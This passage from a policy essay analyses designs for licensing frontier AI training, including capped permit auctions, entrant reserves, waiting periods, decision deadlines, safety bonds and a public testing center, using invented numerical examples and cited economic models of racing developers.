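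Reserving one permit for companies that don't yet build frontier models reverses the result. The newcomer gets a permit whatever C does, so C has no reason to pay to keep it out and bids only up to 6 for the other two permits. A and B win them at 6 each. The total value rises to 25, though C has to stop training frontier models until the next round. If the best newcomer valued a permit at only 4, reserving one would lower the total to 22. A minimum price of 5 would prevent this, because the reserved permit would go unsold and return to the main auction.

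Now suppose the government gives the permits to the first three companies to apply, and each week that a company moves its application forward costs it 1. The newcomer can afford to apply seven weeks early and C can afford eight, so A, B and C all apply just over seven weeks early and the newcomer gives up. Together they spend about 21, the same as they would have paid in the auction, but nobody receives the money because the companies have spent it on rushed work. The public may also lose if the companies saved time by skipping tests.

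A first-come rule also favors whichever company is least bothered by skipping tests. If the newcomer cared half as much about skipped tests, each week of haste would lower its payoff by only 0.5, so it could apply up to 14 weeks early and win a permit. It would then have won partly because it was careless, under a rule meant to identify capable developers.

| Rule | Who gets a permit | Value in use | Paid to the government | Lost to haste |
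|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come | A, B, C | 24 | 0 | About 21 |
| Grandfathering | A, B, C | 24 | 0 | 0, if nobody saw it coming |
| Open auction | A, B, C | 24 | 21 | 0 |
| Lottery without resale | Any three of the four | 23.25 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Uncapped qualification license | All four | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Auction with one permit reserved | A, B, newcomer | 25 | 12, plus what the newcomer pays | 0 |

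Under grandfathering, letting holders trade permits wouldn't help the newcomer, because C would want at least 8 for its permit and the newcomer would pay at most 7.

The table leaves out the danger to the public, which is the reason for having a cap. Going from three well-chosen permits to four adds 6 to the value in use, so the cap is worthwhile only if a fourth developer would add expected harm worth more than 6.

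If a government does auction permits, it should sell them all at once. *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) shows what can go wrong when they are sold one by one. Suppose one company wants two permits worth 5 each, and a rival wants a single permit worth 4. If the company wins the first sale, it will have to pay 4 to beat the rival in the second. If it lets the rival win the first, it can have the second permit for nothing. Winning the first permit is therefore worth only 1 more to the company than losing it, so the rival gets it despite valuing it less. The paper also notes that bidders in American spectrum auctions used the last digits of their bids to warn others away from particular licenses. Such signals would be easier to send in an AI auction, where every bidder would know the others, so the regulator should require round numbers or sealed bids.

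### What a qualification license leaves undone

An uncapped qualification license avoids the foreclosure problem because incumbents can't shut out rivals by buying up the available licenses. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares this kind of licensing with the rules for nuclear reactors, which require one approval to build a reactor and another to operate it. An AI developer could need approval of its security and testing plans before training a model, then approval of its test results before using the model internally or releasing it.

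Developers would still race if a license only required more safety work. Gan models a rule that makes every laboratory devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. Three racing laboratories would take computing power away from customers to raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their total, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. If the rule also set a common pace for research, the chance would fall to 4 percent. The model probably overstates how much laboratories would speed up, because its laboratories give no weight to customer revenue during the race. But a developer with better safeguards could plausibly feel able to go faster.

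Gan makes the same point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. It is voluntary and sets no limit on speed.

It also matters who runs the test. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and Congress wrote the laws it enforces. They prefer an expert agency responsible for both safety testing and competition. Their argument is especially strong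 for licensing, because an industry body would let incumbents decide what a new competitor had to prove.

A licensing law must also specify which developers need a license. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may design training runs that fall just below any compute threshold. Regulators would also have to settle questions such as whether to count the computing power used to produce artificial training data. A threshold of 10^26 operations would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at coding in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. A spending threshold is harder to avoid, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. The law could require a license from any developer that exceeded either threshold.

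### Why a waiting period leaves the order of finish unchanged

A uniform waiting period adds the same number of days to everyone's schedule, so a developer that finishes a model 30 days before a rival keeps its 30-day lead.

In Gan's model, a laboratory's chance of winning depends only on how far it is ahead of or behind its rivals. Each month's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, whether the waiting period is zero days or 90. Developers therefore have as much reason to finish a model quickly as they would without a wait, and they race to start the waiting period.

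The wait gives people time to find problems. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was accelerating took 11 weeks, which is longer than the 60-day minimum Amodei suggests and far longer than Anthropic's own 14 days. Testing a single model may take less time. In Gan's calibration, each month of safety research lowers the danger from all later stages by about 8 percent, although the models already in use remain dangerous in the meantime. Three-quarters of the danger in that calibration falls in the second half of the climb to superhuman AI, which three racing laboratories cover in only about three months. A single 60-day wait would lengthen that period by two-thirds.

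Even a moderate delay can help if it binds everyone. Gan finds that the best common limit on research that delays development by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

Critics can fairly object that an equal wait suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A government could make only the leader wait, so that others could catch up. Similarly, when firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model manage to pace themselves, the leader eventually pauses while the follower keeps racing to catch up. But in Armstrong's model, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Closing the gap, which an equal wait avoids, could therefore make the race more dangerous unless the law also limited what developers did once they were level.

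Developers could weaken a waiting period in several ways:

- A company might call capability research safety work. Anthropic's version lets safety and security teams use a new model immediately, as Parekh notes, and a legal wait would probably need the same exemption.
- If the wait applied only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could improve its models in steps too small to count. A series of models that scored just below the legal cutoff would be a sign of this.
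- A company could declare a model finished to start the clock, then keep training it. Evaluators could detect this by comparing the model at the start and end of the wait, and the law could restart the clock after any large improvement.

A company that secretly ignored the waiting period would gain on every rival that obeyed it. Amodei says "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Suspicion can cause similar harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can see at once when a rival stops but may doubt that it is acting rationally. When trust is low in this model, they never stop, and disaster is certain. A waiting period therefore needs records of which models each company uses in its research, and inspectors its competitors trust.

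### Application windows and decision deadlines

A government that caps the number of permits can accept applications in batches instead of awarding permits first come, first served. If the window runs from March 1 to March 14, a company gains nothing by applying on the first day.

The closing date can itself create a rush, because a company that misses it might have to wait six months for the next application window. The risk is greatest if applicants must submit finished test results, and smaller if they submit only a plan. A regulator should look for applications that arrive in the last few days and then need many corrections. More frequent windows would reduce the pressure to rush by shortening the wait.

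Batches of applications can also overwhelm reviewers. Suppose an agency can examine two applications at a time, each review takes 45 days, and the law gives the agency 60 days to decide. If five companies apply together, the agency finishes two reviews on day 45, two on day 90 and one on day 135, so three of the five decisions are late.

OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that a federal center evaluate the most capable models before release, with developers free to release their models if the center missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that this rule is weakest when the center is busiest. In the example, three models would be cleared for release without a completed test, and companies would have a reason to apply at the same time. A growing share of approvals from expired deadlines instead of decisions would be the warning sign.

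Automatic refusal has the opposite defect, since officials could keep out a newcomer by doing nothing, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did to World Airways for more than six years. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as a better response to a missed deadline. A law could allow one extension, require written reasons for it, and then let the applicant ask a court to order a decision. If newcomers received extensions more often than incumbents with similar plans, that would suggest that examiners favored incumbents or understood only incumbents' methods.

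Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in an AI regulator. For training licenses, that speed should come from having enough examiners, because a deadline can't make up for missing expertise.

### Short terms and forfeiture for disuse

A one-year permit that doesn't renew automatically gives others a regular chance to compete for it. It also stops an early winner from treating the permit as property.

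A developer may rush to use a permit before it expires. Suppose preparation takes three months and training takes five. A 12-month permit leaves four months to pause if something goes wrong, while a nine-month permit leaves one. A developer that found a serious problem in the eighth month of the shorter term would have a strong reason to ignore it. The law could exclude a pause from the term if an independent evaluator agreed that the pause was justified. If training runs and requests to skip tests still clustered near the end of the term, the term would be too short.

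Short terms also discourage safety work that takes years to pay off, for the reason Weyl and Zhang gave about slow projects. A regulator could reduce this effect by crediting a company's published safety research in its next application, but the credit would favor companies that had held permits before.

Forfeiture for disuse is meant to stop C from buying a permit and leaving it idle. But it penalizes a developer that delays training to improve its security, as Anthropic did in November. To keep its permit, that developer might train too early or start a pointless run just large enough to count as use, much as Lufthansa flew unnecessary flights. Regulators would see signs of such behavior in runs that began just before the deadline and produced models nobody used.

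A rising charge on unused permits would usually be better. In the invented example, keeping the newcomer out is worth 2 to C, so if C had no other use for the permit, C would give it up once the charge exceeded 2. The charge should stop during a pause that an evaluator has approved, and a company that returns its permit early should get part of its money back. A company could still claim to be pausing for safety when it was really blocking a rival, so the evaluator would need to see what work the company was doing.

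### Resale and holding limits

Free resale could undo an entrant reserve within days. In the example, the newcomer's permit is worth 7 to the newcomer and 8 to C, because C would gain the right to train and also remove a competitor. Both would benefit from a sale at 7.5. A lottery has the same weakness whenever the newcomer wins and C doesn't.

A bar on resale prevents a direct sale, but C could still buy the whole company, as Rogers eventually bought Mobilicity, or pay it to train a model for C's use. The bar therefore has to cover takeovers and exclusive contracts. It also leaves permits with companies that turn out to be bad at using them. Letting holders return permits to the government for a partial refund would fix much of this second problem without letting them choose the buyer. If permits sat idle while qualified applicants couldn't get one, that would show the refund was too small.

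Holding limits would stop one company from taking several permits. They should cover computing power as well as permits, since a company with one permit and no limit on its use could outspend everyone else. Regulators would also have to decide when a supplier of computing power controls its customer. OpenAI, for example, trained its models in Microsoft's data centers, an arrangement Smith used to illustrate licensing. Regulators should investigate permit holders that share chips, staff and investors and submit nearly identical plans.

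A strict limit that gave every license holder the same small allowance of compute could make the race more dangerous. Holders would probably end up closer together in capability, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong's model. A looser limit that allowed some differences might be safer, but it would also let a leader stay ahead for longer. Entry and safety therefore conflict directly, and the available models are too simple to show where the limit should be.

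### Safety bonds

A developer could pay a deposit before training and get it back if nothing went wrong. Suppose the deposit is $1 billion and an extra precaution would lower the chance of losing it from 3 to 1 percent. The precaution would save the developer $20 million on average, so the developer would pay up to that much for it.

Tying up a $1 billion deposit would cost very little for a company spending tens of billions on AI, but it would cost a newcomer whose investors wanted a 10 percent return $100 million a year, less any interest the government paid. Setting the deposit in proportion to the size of the training run would help newcomers, but the harm from a dangerous model doesn't shrink with its developer's budget.

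A bond also encourages companies to hide accidents, and it requires the government to define what counts as one. Khan notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. If outside evaluators and whistleblowers kept finding problems while companies reported fewer, the bond would probably be encouraging concealment. Regulators could return part of the bond to companies that reported an accident promptly.

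Compulsory insurance would let newcomers pay a yearly premium instead of a large deposit. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurers could also tighten or loosen safety requirements as they learned more about the risks. However, insurers have little experience of serious AI accidents to base prices on, and no insurer could pay for the worst ones. Bonds and insurance are therefore most useful for accidents that a company could survive.

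### Shared testing

A public testing center would help newcomers more directly. If a full set of tests costs $20 million, it would take 0.2 percent of the budget of a company spending $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one spending $100 million. Khan describes mandatory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier. A center that based its fees on company size could charge startups less without lowering the standard.

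Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government could test models itself more quickly than it could build a market of licensed private testers. Government testers would also have access to secret information about weapons and hacking. A House draft from earlier in 2026 implied about $100 million a year for the federal evaluation center. Khan thinks the main constraints at that funding level would be expert salaries and secure computing facilities, since running tests takes much less computing power than training.

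The center would have to hire people from the companies it tested, and some would hope to return. Conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before staff could rejoin a developer would reduce this problem but make hiring harder. A newcomer might also fear that its methods would leak to competitors through the center's former staff.

If all developers rely on one center, they share its blind spots. Developers would learn what the tests covered, and a model could pass them while remaining dangerous in other ways. The regulator could check for this by giving a few approved models to outside researchers with different tests. If those researchers often found serious problems, the center's approval would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Long waits for newcomers would be another sign of failure, because established companies could afford to test elsewhere while waiting.

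### Matching the design to the aim

| Aim | Most suitable design | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Keep careless developers out | Uncapped qualification license | Tests and plans predict danger reasonably well, and officials can't ask whether the market needs another developer |
| Slow everyone down | The same license, with a common limit on capability research and a waiting period | Inspectors can detect secret work, and developers outside the system are well behind |
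| Limit the total amount of training | Capped permits with a compute allowance, a qualification test, a single auction and an entrant reserve | Danger rises with total training, the regulator can set a sensible cap, and serious newcomers exist |
| Raise money | Open auction | Bidders don't collude, and the government accepts that some will pay to exclude others |
| Impose a cap within weeks | Grandfathering for one short term, based on years before anyone expected it | The government replaces it before holders come to depend on it |

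A lottery would be useful mainly for choosing among newcomers that had all qualified for a reserved permit and seemed equally good. First-come allocation is the worst choice for frontier training because it works best when a government needs people to search for something unknown, and AI developers already know what to pursue.

An uncapped license with a common limit on research looks best for discouraging unsafe racing without protecting incumbents. Incumbents have no scarce permits to buy up, and the common limit slows them without fixing how many companies can compete. The main weakness is that each new company at the frontier may add danger. In Gan's standard version, the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so an extra one does no harm under a common limit. But if each laboratory adds its own hazard, adding a fourth laboratory to three raises the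 total by a third, even when all four obey the limit.

In that case, a cap with an entrant reserve has an important advantage, because the newcomer replaces an existing developer instead of adding to the total. But the system is much more complicated, since officials must set the cap, identify genuine newcomers and watch for disguised sales. They would also have to stop a working company from training frontier models, and that company would fight the decision in court and in Congress.

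A government could begin with the uncapped license and add a cap if the danger turned out to depend on the number of developers. It would have to say from the start that it would never allocate capped permits by past training. Otherwise, companies would train more before the cap to qualify for permits.
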